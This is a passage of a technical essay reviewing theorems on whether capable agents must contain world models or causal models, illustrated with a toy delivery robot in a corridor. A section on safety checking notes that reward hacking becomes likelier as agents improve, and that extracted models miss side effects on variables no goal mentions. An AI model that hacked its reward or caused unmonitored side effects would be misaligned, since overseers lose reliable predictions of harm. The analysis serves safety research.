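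At every depth and level of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction still worked because their average regret was fairly low, which shows that the method can work under weaker conditions than the theorem requires. But these agents had an explicit model from the start. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not whether an agent trained by trial and error would acquire one.

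### Agents that act at random

The proof relies on the agent making the same choice whenever it faces the same situation. An agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives succeeds half the time on any either-or goal, which is at least half as often as the best agent. It satisfies the competence assumption on these goals with δ = 0.5, even though its choices give no information about the environment.

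*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an observer can still recover the transition probabilities from an agent that randomizes, as long as δ is below the coin-tosser's 0.5. The estimates are less accurate, however. For P = 0.5 and depth 101, randomization raises the error bound at δ = 0 from 0.07 to 0.11.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. With ten presses, the either-or goal for k = 7 is a list of 1,024 sequences of successes and failures. Harwood and colleagues consider this class of goals unnatural. Cifuentes needs only two sequences per goal, an unbroken run of successes or one of failures. With the worn button, the chance of three openings in a row is 0.343, of one failure 0.3, and of four openings in a row 0.240. So an optimal robot prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings.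 These two choices alone place P between 0.682 and 0.725. For deterministic agents with δ below 0.5, the error from such goals falls in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) also allows random choices, and replaces the worst-case failure rate with average regret over all the either-or goals. An observer estimates P by adding up the agent's probability of choosing "more than k" for every k from 0 to N, subtracting a half from the sum and dividing by N. For P = 0.7 and N = 10, an optimal agent chooses "more than k" for the seven values from 0 to 6, so the estimate is 6.5/10 = 0.65. If the agent picks the better alternative only nine times in ten, the sum is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7 and the estimate is 0.62.

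A limit on average regret is easier to satisfy than a worst-case limit, but it supports a weaker conclusion. One part of Nayebi's error bound shrinks as N grows, but another is proportional to the average regret and doesn't shrink, however long the goals become. In a large environment, a low average may also show very little. Any action in the corridor leads to only one or two of the 80 states, so most of the either-or goals concern transitions that never happen. A robot that always chooses "at most k" is right about all of those, so its average regret is only about 1/80, or 0.0125, even though the table extracted from its choices would contain only zeros.

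A robot that ignores the fountain can do almost as well. Suppose it predicts the position and door perfectly but treats all eight phases as equally likely at the next step. Its average regret is about 0.02, even though every goal involves a phase. This robot would meet a requirement that average regret be about 0.02, but it violates the worst-case assumption because it is bound to fail at some goals about the fountain.

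### States the agent cannot see

Richens and colleagues assume the agent sees the full state, and they leave open what it would have to learn about hidden variables. Cifuentes and Nayebi answer that question differently because they choose different goals.

Cifuentes keeps the goals about true states, even if the agent can't observe them, and finds that the theorem for random agents still holds. If the robot's camera is covered, every state looks the same to it, but it can still bet on "at most seven openings" or "more than seven" and then move at random until it has pressed the button ten times in the required situation. Random movement is optimal here because there is no deadline. The robot may achieve the goal without ever finding out, but it has to know the button's reliability to make the right bet. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

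The result depends on the goals involving things the agent can't observe. If the goals concern only observations, and every state produces the same observation, the transition probabilities don't affect which policy is best, so an observer can't recover any of them. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions can be recovered in less extreme cases.

Nayebi uses goals about future observations. After some history, the agent bets on whether a given sequence of actions will produce a given result. An agent with low average regret must get most of these bets right, except those that are nearly even. But the probabilities can't be recovered from the bets alone. For example, the best bet is "on" whether a hidden switch is on with probability 0.6 or 0.9.

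Nayebi recovers the probability by letting the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With K evenly spaced lotteries and average regret δ̄, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

Another of Nayebi's theorems is about memory. Suppose a curtain hides both the door and the lamp, so the robot has to remember whether it left the door open. Two histories can then end with the same camera image but require opposite bets on whether the next move right will succeed. A robot whose memory is the same after both histories must get one bet wrong. If such pairs of histories are common enough in testing, a robot with low regret must have a memory that tells the two histories apart.

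The memory doesn't have to contain anything else. Nayebi considers agents that keep only the distinctions they need for bets they can make with confidence, and shows that any two such agents with vanishing regret have the same memory states up to relabelling. Such an agent will not remember the fountain's phase unless some bet depends on the fountain.

### Variables that no goal mentions

In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, goals are defined in terms of fully specified states. To recover how the fountain passes from phase 4 to phase 5, the observer has to give the robot goals that involve those phases, even though they are irrelevant to deliveries. The theorem therefore allows that a robot trained only to deliver parcels can ignore the fountain.

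One can also ask about an agent with very many goals, none of which mentions the fountain. The definitions of Richens and colleagues are enough to settle this. Divide the state into two parts, X and Y, and suppose that

- every goal mentions only X and the agent's actions;
- Y never affects X, so that P(x′, y′ | x, y, a) = P(x′ | x, a) × Q(y′ | x, y, a, x′).

Q is the law for Y. It can be anything, and it may depend on what the agent does.

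Whether the agent achieves a goal depends only on the sequence of actions and values of X. After any action, the chance of each next value of X is P(x′ | x, a), whatever the value of Y. A policy that uses Y can therefore do no better than the best policy that ignores it. At most, the policy could use Y to choose randomly between actions, and the best of those actions is at least as good as a random mixture of them.

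It follows that some policy based only on the goal and the history of X is optimal for every goal about X, at any depth. This policy does not depend on Q, so it is optimal for every possible law for Y. An observer who has the whole policy and knows it is optimal can't rule out any of those laws. Other optimal policies may respond to Y, for example by using it to break ties, but competence does not require this.

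In the corridor, X is the position and door, and Y is the phase of the fountain. The fountain could run backwards, stop or change phase at random, and the same robot would still be perfect at every goal about the position and the door. We could work out the button's reliability from the robot's policy, because the theorem applies to the smaller environment with ten combinations of position and door. But mastering any number of these goals would not guarantee that the policy contained information about how the fountain works.

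The second condition separates the fountain from the door. Suppose the goals concern only the robot's position. The door still affects whether the robot can move from position 3 to position 4, so it does not qualify as Y. If the robot is in front of a shut door and must choose between trying to reach position 4 in two steps and an alternative with a known chance of success, the right choice depends on how often the button works. So upstream variables are recoverable at least to the extent that they affect something the goals concern.

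The lamp matches the door in all 80 states, so a goal that mentions the lamp is equivalent to one that mentions the door. The recovered transition function doesn't show which controls the other. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that an agent can achieve many goals without knowing which of two variables that change together causes the other. According to an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, the agent does need to know this to cope with a changed environment.

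Nayebi concedes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states its goals never test, writing that "necessity is task-relative". Zhu similarly holds that world models in general need to capture only the properties that matter for their purpose.

How much of its environment an agent must model therefore depends on how much of it affects the agent's goals. The instructions for a general household robot could mention almost any object in the house, and many of the objects they never mention would still affect the ones they do. Such a robot may be able to leave few variables out of its model. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a small set of simple tasks could, in principle, give an agent enough knowledge to generalize to any task. If the argument about X and Y is right, the tasks in that small set must together depend, directly or indirectly, on every variable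 that later tasks will involve.

### Using an extracted model to check safety

Several AI safety proposals need an accurate model of the environment so that people can check the consequences of an agent's plan before it acts. Richens and colleagues worry that agents trained without explicit models may become capable faster than people learn to model those agents' environments. They see their theorem as a possible solution because it guarantees that an observer can extract an accurate model from any sufficiently capable agent. The model also becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long-term goals, which is when the researchers expect reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) and similar problems to matter most.

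There is no such guarantee for variables that the goals ignore. Suppose the fountain sometimes soaks parcels that the robot carries past position 2, and that no goal involves whether a parcel is wet. Wet parcels move along the corridor just like dry ones, so wetness satisfies both conditions on Y. The same policy is optimal whether the fountain ruins every parcel or none, so a model extracted from that policy can't be relied on to predict the damage. Q may depend on the agent's actions, so the argument covers harm the agent causes as well as events it doesn't cause. Unwanted side effects often involve variables that nobody thought to include in a goal.

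An observer could still give the robot either-or goals about wet parcels. The procedure would return an estimate whether or not the robot had learned anything about them. If the robot always chose "at most k", for instance, the estimate would be about zero, and the observer might conclude that the parcels stay dry. To trust the estimate, she needs to know that the robot is competent at these goals. She could find out by letting it carry parcels past the fountain many times, but then she could count the wet ones and would not need the robot's policy.

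The extracted model is more useful where such trials are too dangerous or expensive, but then she needs other grounds for assuming that the agent is competent. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, true or false. The recovered beliefs could help people predict what the agent will do, but they would be a poor basis for judging whether a plan is safe if the agent is wrong about the plan's effects.

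## The case that an agent must model the causes of its reward to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, keep one goal and vary the environment, whereas the many-goals theorem does the reverse. They prove that if an agent still does well after a large enough range of changes, an observer can work out the causes of its reward from its policies. These include causes that don't appear in the reward formula and that the agent never sees.

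In a conference talk on the paper, Richens and Everitt describe a medical assistant that learns to diagnose diseases from records of symptoms and treatments. In the records, people take painkillers when they feel ill, so painkiller use is evidence of illness. If a user instead takes them every day because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches, an assistant that has learned only how often painkiller use and illness occur together is likely to misjudge the case.

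### Causal graphs and interventions

The theorem applies most directly to tasks with a single decision that doesn't affect the environment, so this example simplifies the delivery robot's task. Suppose the door is shut at the start of each day. A caretaker presses the button on eight mornings in ten, and pressing it opens the door nine times in ten. The robot then chooses a route from a depot, where a camera shows it the lamp and the fountain but not the door. Taking the corridor earns a reward of 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut. A detour outdoors always earns 0.6.

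A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here the arrows run from the press to the door and from the door to the lamp. A *causal Bayesian network* adds the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes, and the product of these gives the probability of any combination:

P(press, door, lamp) = P(press) × P(door | press) × P(lamp | door).

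An *intervention* changes one of these factors and leaves the others alone. When the robot sees the lamp on, it can be sure the door is open. If an electrician rewires the lamp to stay on, only the last factor changes, and the door is still open on 72% of mornings.

A *causal influence diagram* adds the agent's decision and its *utility*, which here is the reward. Arrows run from the lamp and the fountain to the robot's choice of route, because the robot can see both before choosing. Arrows also run from the door and the route to the utility. A variable is an *ancestor* of the utility if a path of arrows leads from it to the utility.

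### The theorem

Richens and Everitt consider *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't refer to any other variable. Examples include holding the door shut, moving the fountain on by two phases, and covering the camera. A *mixture* applies one of several interventions at random. The agent receives a description of the mixture, including the probabilities, but doesn't learn which intervention took place.

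By the theorem, the optimal policies under all such mixtures determine the causal graph and the joint distribution over all ancestors of the utility, for almost all decision problems that meet two assumptions.

One assumption is that the decision doesn't affect any variable that affects the utility. Prediction and classification usually satisfy this, but the original delivery task doesn't, because the robot opens the door itself. The other assumption is that no single policy is best under every distribution of the environment's variables. Without it, an agent could cope with any change by keeping the same policy. The observer must also know the utility function and the list of variables, and the list must include all common causes of the variables on it.

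Real agents seldom receive a description of what has changed. Richens and Everitt reply that the description only makes the task easier, since an agent that copes without it could ignore it. Any knowledge an agent needs to cope with announced changes is therefore also necessary for unannounced ones.

### Reading a probability from the point where the choice flips

Suppose an observer wants to know how reliable the button is. She covers the camera and describes a mixture to the robot. With probability q the caretaker presses the button, and otherwise someone holds the door shut. If the button works with probability p, the corridor is worth qp on average and the detour is worth 0.6. An optimal robot takes the detour when q is small and switches to the corridor at

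q = 0.6 / p.

The observer tries different values of q and finds that the robot switches at 2/3. She concludes that p = 0.6 / (2/3) = 0.9.

The same method gives her the other probabilities, as long as she chooses a second intervention that reverses the robot's preference.

| What she wants to know | With probability q | Otherwise | Robot switches at q = | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the door is open after a press | the caretaker presses | someone holds the door shut | 0.667 | 0.9 |
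| Chance that it is open without a press | the caretaker doesn't press | someone holds the door open | 0.4 | 0 |
| Chance that it is open on an ordinary morning | nothing changes | someone holds the door shut | 0.833 | 0.72 |

The results in the top two rows differ, so the press must affect the door. The bottom row then shows how often the caretaker presses the button. The door opens on 72% of mornings and the button works 90% of the time, so the caretaker must press it on 80% of mornings. The general proof works backwards from the utility in the same way, recovering the variables that affect it directly, then their causes, then the causes of those.

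An observer can infer less precise values from an imperfect robot. Suppose the robot's expected reward can fall short of the best possible by up to δ after any change. With δ = 0.03, it may take either route when the corridor is worth between 0.57 and 0.63, so it can switch anywhere between q = 0.633 and q = 0.7. The estimate of the button's reliability then lies between 0.857 and 0.947. Doubling δ to 0.06 roughly doubles the width of this range, which becomes 0.818 to 1. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error grows linearly with δ for small δ. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it can omit weak ones. For instance, if damp weather reduced the button's reliability from 0.90 to 0.88, an observer of a robot with δ = 0.03 couldn't tell that the weather mattered.

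Richens and Everitt tested the method in 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two possible decisions and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method still identified the direction of causation in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. As in the experiment on the many-goals theorem, the agent's choices came from an explicit model, so the result supports only the extraction method.

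### Which ignored variables the theorem covers

Upstream variables are ancestors of the utility, so the theorem covers them. The robot sees neither the door nor the button, but one can infer from its choices how both behave. The robot needs this knowledge only because the environment can change. On ordinary mornings, the best policy is to take the corridor when the lamp is on, however reliable the button is.

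The lamp has no effect on the door or on what each route earns. It can influence the reward only because the robot sees it and acts on it. Richens and Everitt count this as a path to the utility through the decision, and a separate part of their proof deals with such variables. The observer lets the robot see the lamp and describes a new mixture. With probability q someone holds the door open and the lamp works normally, and otherwise someone holds the door shut and switches the lamp on. Write ℓ for the chance that the lamp lights when the door is open. When the robot sees the lamp on, the corridor is the better choice if

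0.4 × qℓ > 0.6 × (1 − q),

because the corridor earns 0.4 more than the detour if the door is open and 0.6 less if it is shut. The robot switches at q = 0.6, so ℓ = 1.

The observer can also find out which of the two controls the other. She covers the camera again and repeats the test for an ordinary morning, once with the lamp held on and once with it held off. The robot switches at 0.833 both times, so the lamp doesn't affect the door. The many-goals theorem doesn't establish which one controls the other.

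The result also limits what training can achieve. In an example from the paper, a model predicts a label from features that the label causes, much as a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. Ordinary training data shows how often each label occurs with each feature, but it generally doesn't show which causes which. Without further data or assumptions, no learning method can guarantee good predictions after every change to the features or the labels. Unlabelled features from changed environments can help, because a change to the labels also alters the features they cause.

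The fountain turns out to be a harder case. If the camera can't see it, it isn't an ancestor of the utility, and the theorem doesn't cover it. But if the camera can see it, it is an ancestor through the decision, just like the lamp. Suppose all eight phases are equally likely. With probability q someone holds the door shut and lets the fountain run, and otherwise someone holds the door open and stops the fountain in phase 4. If the robot sees phase 4, it should take the corridor when

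0.4 × (1 − q) > 0.6 × q × P(phase 4).

It switches at q = 0.842, from which the observer can calculate that phase 4 normally occurs one time in eight.

The fountain still has no effect on the door. But the mixture changes both at once, so phase 4 becomes evidence that the door is open, and the strength of that evidence depends on how common phase 4 is otherwise. The fountain no longer meets the definition of an irrelevant variable there. If the robot faced only changes that didn't link the fountain to the door, it could ignore the fountain and stay optimal, and an observer could infer nothing about the phase from its choices.

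The theorem therefore requires the agent to cope with every local intervention on every variable, and with every mixture of these interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that handle a smaller range of changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't establish how much.

### Variables that change only the variance

The theorem holds for only "almost all" decision problems because some finely balanced ones are exceptions. In an example from Richens and Everitt, a variable X sets the variance of Y, whose average is always zero, and the utility is the decision plus Y. Changing X changes how much the outcome varies, but not the expected utility or the best decision. An agent can therefore be optimal after every change without knowing anything about X.

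On its route, a wet floor might delay the robot by either zero or four minutes, with equal probability, while a dry floor always delays it by two. If the reward falls by the same amount for each minute of delay, the corridor is worth the same on average whether wet or dry, so the robot can ignore the floor. But if the parcel spoils after three minutes, the robot needs to know whether the floor is wet. Exceptions like the first case depend on an exact balance, which would have probability zero if the environment's probabilities and the utility were drawn from a smooth distribution.

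The wet floor is also an exception only while nothing else about the delay changes. One of the theorem's interventions shortens every four-minute delay to two minutes. The average delay is then one minute on a wet floor and two on a dry one, so the floor can affect which route is best. In the paper's example, adding Y to the utility never affects which decision is best, so no intervention on Y has a similar effect. The example therefore already violates the assumption that the best policy depends on the environment, and it doesn't show that the theorem needs a separate exception.

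### When actions change the environment

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that an agent's decisions can't affect its environment. They made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs and expected that they could drop it. In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, Ceriscioli (2026) argues that the assumption limits the theorem to very few tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model even if their actions change the environment.

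Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025) explains its method with a small example. An agent chooses 0 or 1 and earns a reward if its choice matches a variable A. The choice also affects another variable, B, which may in turn affect A. An observer considers an intervention that sets B to 0, so the agent's choice can no longer influence A through B. She mixes this with an intervention that sets A to 1 and finds that the agent's choice flips when the probability of the first intervention is 5/7. This implies that A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is 0. The same procedure gives a probability of 0.1 when B is 1, so B must affect A.

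This version of the method is significantly limited because the observer must already know which variables the action directly affects, what else affects them, and with what probabilities. If the robot pressed the button itself and the door opened within the same time step, the observer would have to supply the button's reliability. The agent must also be exactly optimal.

Ceriscioli and Mohan partly avoid the first problem in tasks with many time steps. They treat the agent's previous action as another variable that the observer can set, so the observer no longer has to know in advance how that action affects the next step. In principle, the observer could then recover the button's reliability. However, they evaluate the latest action by its immediate reward and require that no action be best in every state. The original delivery task fails this condition because moving right earns 1 at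 position 4 and no action earns anything elsewhere, so moving right is never worse than the alternatives. Adding a small penalty for each move would satisfy the condition.

The method is still far from practical because the number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the AIhub interview *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli calls the algorithm mainly theoretical and says no scalable version exists yet. He hopes that such a version could take causal knowledge from one trained agent, such as a rover, and use it to train another in the same environment, such as a drone.

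### New environments compared with new goals

Richens and Everitt also prove that, conversely, a causal model is enough to calculate the best policy after any described intervention, for any utility that depends on the model's variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret is correspondingly small. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) extends this kind of planning to unannounced changes. The planner starts from a causal model and tracks how likely each state is and how likely each possible change is to have occurred.

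Together, these results imply that if an agent adapts optimally to every change in its environment while pursuing one goal, its policies determine the causal model. That model is enough to work out the best policy for every other goal about the same variables. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could help explain how general competence can arise from narrow training objectives. They add that a simple reward may not be enough to produce a causal model, because the training data may lack the necessary information.

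Their comparison shows only that coping with new environments takes at least as much causal knowledge as coping with new goals, not that it takes more. For decisions that don't affect the environment, a short argument shows that it does take more. The best decision for any utility then depends only on how likely each combination of variables is, given what the agent sees. A robot with complete statistics about the press, the door, the lamp and the fountain could therefore choose optimally for every goal without knowing whether the door controls the lamp or the lamp controls the door.

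The statistics from ordinary mornings are the same whether the door controls the lamp or the lamp controls the door, but the robot would need to know which is true if the bulb burned out. If the door controls the lamp, the door is still open on 72% of mornings, so the corridor remains the better route. If the lamp controls the door, the door would be shut, and the robot should take the detour.

When actions affect the environment, new goals also require some causal knowledge, since the agent has to know what its actions do. But new goals in the original corridor wouldn't require the robot to know whether the door controls the lamp.

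However, adapting to new environments doesn't prepare an agent for every goal, because the theorem guarantees only that the agent has modeled the ancestors of its original utility. If the fountain were out of the camera's view, the robot could adapt perfectly to every change that affected its deliveries and still not know when to catch a cup of water.

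## Whether information in a policy amounts to a model

The theorems about many goals and changing environments show that an observer can infer facts about the environment from an agent's choices. One can accept them and still reasonably doubt that the agent has a model, because researchers have previously claimed to prove that a system has an internal model using definitions so loose that a constant policy counted as having one.

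### What the good regulator theorem proves

The best-known of these proofs comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator that responds to a system. The two together determine an outcome Z. Regulation is successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing its entropy:

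H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z).

Entropy is 0 bits for an outcome that is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

Suppose the corridor door is equally likely to be open or shut each evening, and the robot may press the button once before the owner checks the door. The button now works every time, opening a shut door and shutting an open one. A robot that presses if and only if the door is shut always leaves it open, so the entropy of the door's final state is 0. If the robot instead presses at a shut door only eight times in ten, and still never at an open one, the door ends up open nine times in ten and the entropy is 0.47 bits. A regulator that sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another from the same state can lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore never randomizes between actions with different outcomes.

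An optimal regulator may randomize when the choice makes no difference. Suppose a robot has a button that can only open a door, so pressing it does nothing when the door is already open. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to press it then is still optimal, but Conant and Ashby call such regulators "unnecessarily complex" and set them aside. Their theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, whose actions are a deterministic function of the system's state.

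*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) concludes that a successful and simple regulator must be isomorphic with (have the same structure as) the system, that designers have to build models, and that the brain must learn by forming them. The theorem doesn't support these conclusions. Suppose a robot has to make sure a door is open every evening, and it has a button that can open the door but not close it. If the robot presses the button every evening without looking, it always succeeds. Its action is a constant function of the door's state, so the robot would count as a model of the door. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) describes a golf green sloped so that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at an angle of 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, but it doesn't model the location of the hole.

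Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out another weakness. The proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copies the state would also count as a model.

### A repair that makes the agent store a belief

Wentworth's repair begins by giving the regulator an observation instead of the state itself. Suppose the robot's camera is dirty, and its picture can leave the probability that the door is open at 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Wentworth also replaces entropy with expected utility. After an observation x, the robot chooses the action r that maximizes

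Σ P(s | x) u(r, s), summed over the states s.

The probabilities P(s | x) form the *posterior*, which is how likely each state is given the observation. If two pictures lead to the same posterior, the sums are identical and so are the best actions. The simplest optimal robot therefore acts only on the posterior. This argument works because the robot can consider each picture separately, which isn't possible with entropy. If the robot always left the door open after one picture and shut after another, the outcome would be certain given the picture, but its overall entropy would be 1 bit if the two pictures were equally common. Wentworth was unsure whether the result also held for entropy.

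So far, the result concerns only behaviour. The robot acts as if it had calculated a probability, but it could be following a rule that maps pictures directly to actions. To show that the robot must store something, Wentworth adds a delay. The robot sees the picture in the morning, keeps a summary M, and learns its task only in the afternoon. Storage takes resources, so M contains as little information as possible.

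Suppose the corridor earns 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut, while the detour earns an amount that the owner announces in the afternoon. The best route depends on both numbers:

| Chance that the door is open | Detour earns 0.3 | Detour earns 0.6 | Detour earns 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | detour | detour | detour |
| 0.5 | corridor | detour | detour |
| 0.7 | corridor | corridor | detour |
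| 0.9 | corridor | corridor | corridor |

If the detour always earns 0.6, M only has to separate the top two rows from the bottom two. If all three amounts are possible, every row is different, so M must distinguish all four posteriors. Because storage is penalized, M distinguishes nothing else, so it corresponds exactly to the posterior.

Wentworth's general condition is that, for any two observations with different posteriors, the best choice must differ between them in at least one possible task. The set of tasks can therefore be small, and three are enough here. But if the camera's observations could give the robot any posterior probability between 0 and 1, the possible detour rewards would have to include values arbitrarily close to every number in that range.

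The robot has to keep whatever the picture reveals about the variables that affect its possible rewards. That includes the door, but the lamp matters only as evidence about the door. The fountain's phase doesn't matter unless the owner might ask for something that depends on it, such as the cup of water.

Separate tasks about the door and the fountain wouldn't determine the joint posterior over the two. Suppose that after one picture, two possibilities are equally likely. Either the door is open and the fountain is in phase 4, or the door is shut and the fountain is in phase 8. After another picture, the two equally likely possibilities are an open door with phase 8 and a shut door with phase 4. In both cases, the door is open with probability 0.5 and the fountain is in phase 4 with probability 0.5. The robot has to remember which picture it saw only if some task depends on the combination,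 such as getting through the door while the fountain is in phase 4.

In these examples, M is a state representation and doesn't describe what actions do. But Wentworth's "system" can also include fixed facts, such as the button's unknown reliability. If the robot watches ten presses in the morning and may have to bet on the button in the afternoon, M must record how many presses worked. As long as the reliability is constant, M doesn't need to record which of the 1,024 possible sequences occurred. M then contains part of a world model.

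The proof depends on conditions that real agents may not meet. Optimal choices in a rich enough set of tasks guarantee that M determines the posterior, but M is guaranteed to contain nothing more only if storage is penalized. Without that penalty, the robot could keep the whole picture and later use a rule that maps the picture and task directly to an action. Trained networks are rarely optimal, and nothing forces them to store as little as possible. The delay between seeing the door and acting also matters, because a robot that can look at the door again in the afternoon doesn't have to remember anything about it.

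### How much information control requires

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove a bound that applies to imperfect controllers as well. They compare a controller that responds to the state with the best blind controller, which acts without any information about it. The *mutual information* between state and action is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. It must satisfy

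I(state; action) ≥ (entropy removed by the controller) − (most entropy any blind controller could remove).

Their example is a logic gate that works like the toggle button. If the door is equally likely to be open or shut, its state has an entropy of 1 bit. A robot that presses without looking only swaps the two possibilities, so it removes none of this entropy. A robot that sees the door can remove the whole bit, and its action carries 1 bit of information about the door. If the robot misreads the door one time in ten, it removes 0.53 bits and leaves 0.47. The mutual information between its action and the door's state is also 0.53 bits, so this robot meets the bound exactly.

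If the button only opens the door, a blind robot can remove the whole bit, so the bound falls to zero. The bound is therefore correct for the constant policy, whereas that policy counts as a model under the good regulator theorem.

However, sharing mutual information with a variable is a much weaker condition than having a model of it. A wire from the door's latch to the button could carry the same bit and control the door equally well without predicting anything. The bound also concerns only the door's present state. The rule "press if the door is shut, otherwise don't" works because the button is a toggle, and a designer or a training process had to find that rule.

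### Systems that qualify without modelling anything

Thobani wrote his paper because researchers in psychology, neuroscience and robotics cite such theorems as proof that good control needs an internal model. He mentions a guide for new robotics students that cites the good regulator theorem to show that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. The guide also cites the *internal model principle* of control theory, which uses a stricter definition of a model.

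The principle concerns a controller that keeps a machine steady against an outside disturbance. Its assumptions include that regulation eventually becomes perfect and that the controller then needs no further correction. Under its assumptions, the controller's states match those of the disturbance one to one and follow one another by a fixed rule. The policy therefore can't be constant if the disturbance varies.

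Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension still qualifies as a model. Each terrain height corresponds to one length of the spring, so if the terrain levels off by a regular rule, the spring's length follows a regular rule too. But nobody can run the spring ahead of the bicycle to predict the terrain.

One could respond by requiring the controller to keep matching the disturbance without further contact. Thobani then imagines a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. At time 0, a high wave throws the rock up the beach for good, or a low wave drags it to the seabed. The rock also contains a natural clock, such as its pattern of radiation. We can sort its later states into two groups:

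- on the beach at an even time, or on the seabed at an odd time;
- on the beach at an odd time, or on the seabed at an even time.

The rock is in the top group exactly when the wave is high, so it satisfies the definition even though no wave touches it again. But only someone who already knows the pattern of the waves could have chosen these groups.

Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that the agent can use and that help explain the agent's success. Wentworth's summary M nearly meets this standard, because the robot relies on it to choose a route. But the robot must also treat M as a prediction, and the proof doesn't show that it does.

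The many-goals theorem avoids the problem with the rock. Its extraction procedure is the same for every agent and environment, and its only input is the policy, so the observer can't add facts about the button. Richens and colleagues contrast this with training a probe, which can leave it unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe. They also contrast it with results such as Leonard Savage's, which infer beliefs and preferences from behaviour. An observer may be able to assign such beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, and the beliefs needn't match the real environment. But Richens and colleagues don't show that the agent uses the predictions an observer extracts, so their theorem doesn't meet Thobani's full standard.

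### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, defend a version of the old claim with a different sense of "model". They want it to cover the many simple agents in artificial life research that seem to do their tasks without one. In their account, an observer decides which combined states of agent and environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set of good states is closed, meaning that agent and environment never leave it once they are inside. For each internal state x of the agent, the observer attributes the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with x:

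ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in the closed set }.

Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every environment state that the old belief and the reading leave possible. An agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs of this kind that always imply it is meeting its goal.

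Suppose the door stays open, the fountain splashes position 2 in phase 8, and the robot has to keep a parcel dry without using its camera. It could stay at position 5, which would require only one internal state. The closed set pairs that state with all eight phases, so the observer attributes no knowledge of the phase to the robot.

Another robot walks from position 1 to position 5 and back every eight steps, guided by an internal counter. If it starts at position 1 in phase 8, it reaches position 2 only in phases 1 and 7, so the parcel stays dry. A closed set containing only this sequence pairs each value of the counter with one phase, so the observer can say that the robot knows the phase. But the robot could start in any of six of the eight phases and the parcel would stay dry. If the observer includes all six sequences in the closed set, the same robot believes only that the phase is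 one of six.

Virgo and colleagues accept that the beliefs attributed to a system depend on the observer's choices, and that some models are trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must start by building a model.

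Their theorem needs few assumptions, although it covers only deterministic systems in discrete time. But it can't show what an agent has learned, because an observer must already know how the environment behaves in order to find a closed set, whereas in the many-goals theorem the observer learns this from the policy. The new theorem also doesn't require an agent to represent any particular variable. For example, the robot that stays at position 5 has a "model" that contains no information about the fountain's phase.

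### The world as its own model

Brooks argued in 1991 that continual sensing and acting can replace an internal copy of the world. This is a stronger claim than that some models are trivial. Richens and colleagues say the success of model-free agents across many tasks has largely supported Brooks's view, but they also cite growing evidence that these agents learn implicit models.

Brooks's argument works well for the present state of the door, because a robot that can look whenever it needs to doesn't have to keep a record. But looking doesn't show the robot how often a worn button will work in the future, and under the either-or goals it must bet on this before it presses the button. Brooks's view is therefore more convincing for agents that can correct their mistakes as they go than for agents that must commit in advance.

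Even these bets don't require an explicit model. The robot could have a table that lists the best first move for every goal. For ten presses of the worn button, the entries would change from "right" (a bet on more than k openings) to "left" (a bet on at most k) at k = 7. An observer could infer the button's reliability from where the entries change, but the robot would never calculate it. Richens and colleagues allow for this and make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

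This concession doesn't affect their conclusion that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. That conclusion applies to the table too, because filling it in correctly takes the same information. Brooks may be right that a capable agent doesn't need an explicit representation, but the agent must still learn how its environment works to achieve so many goals.

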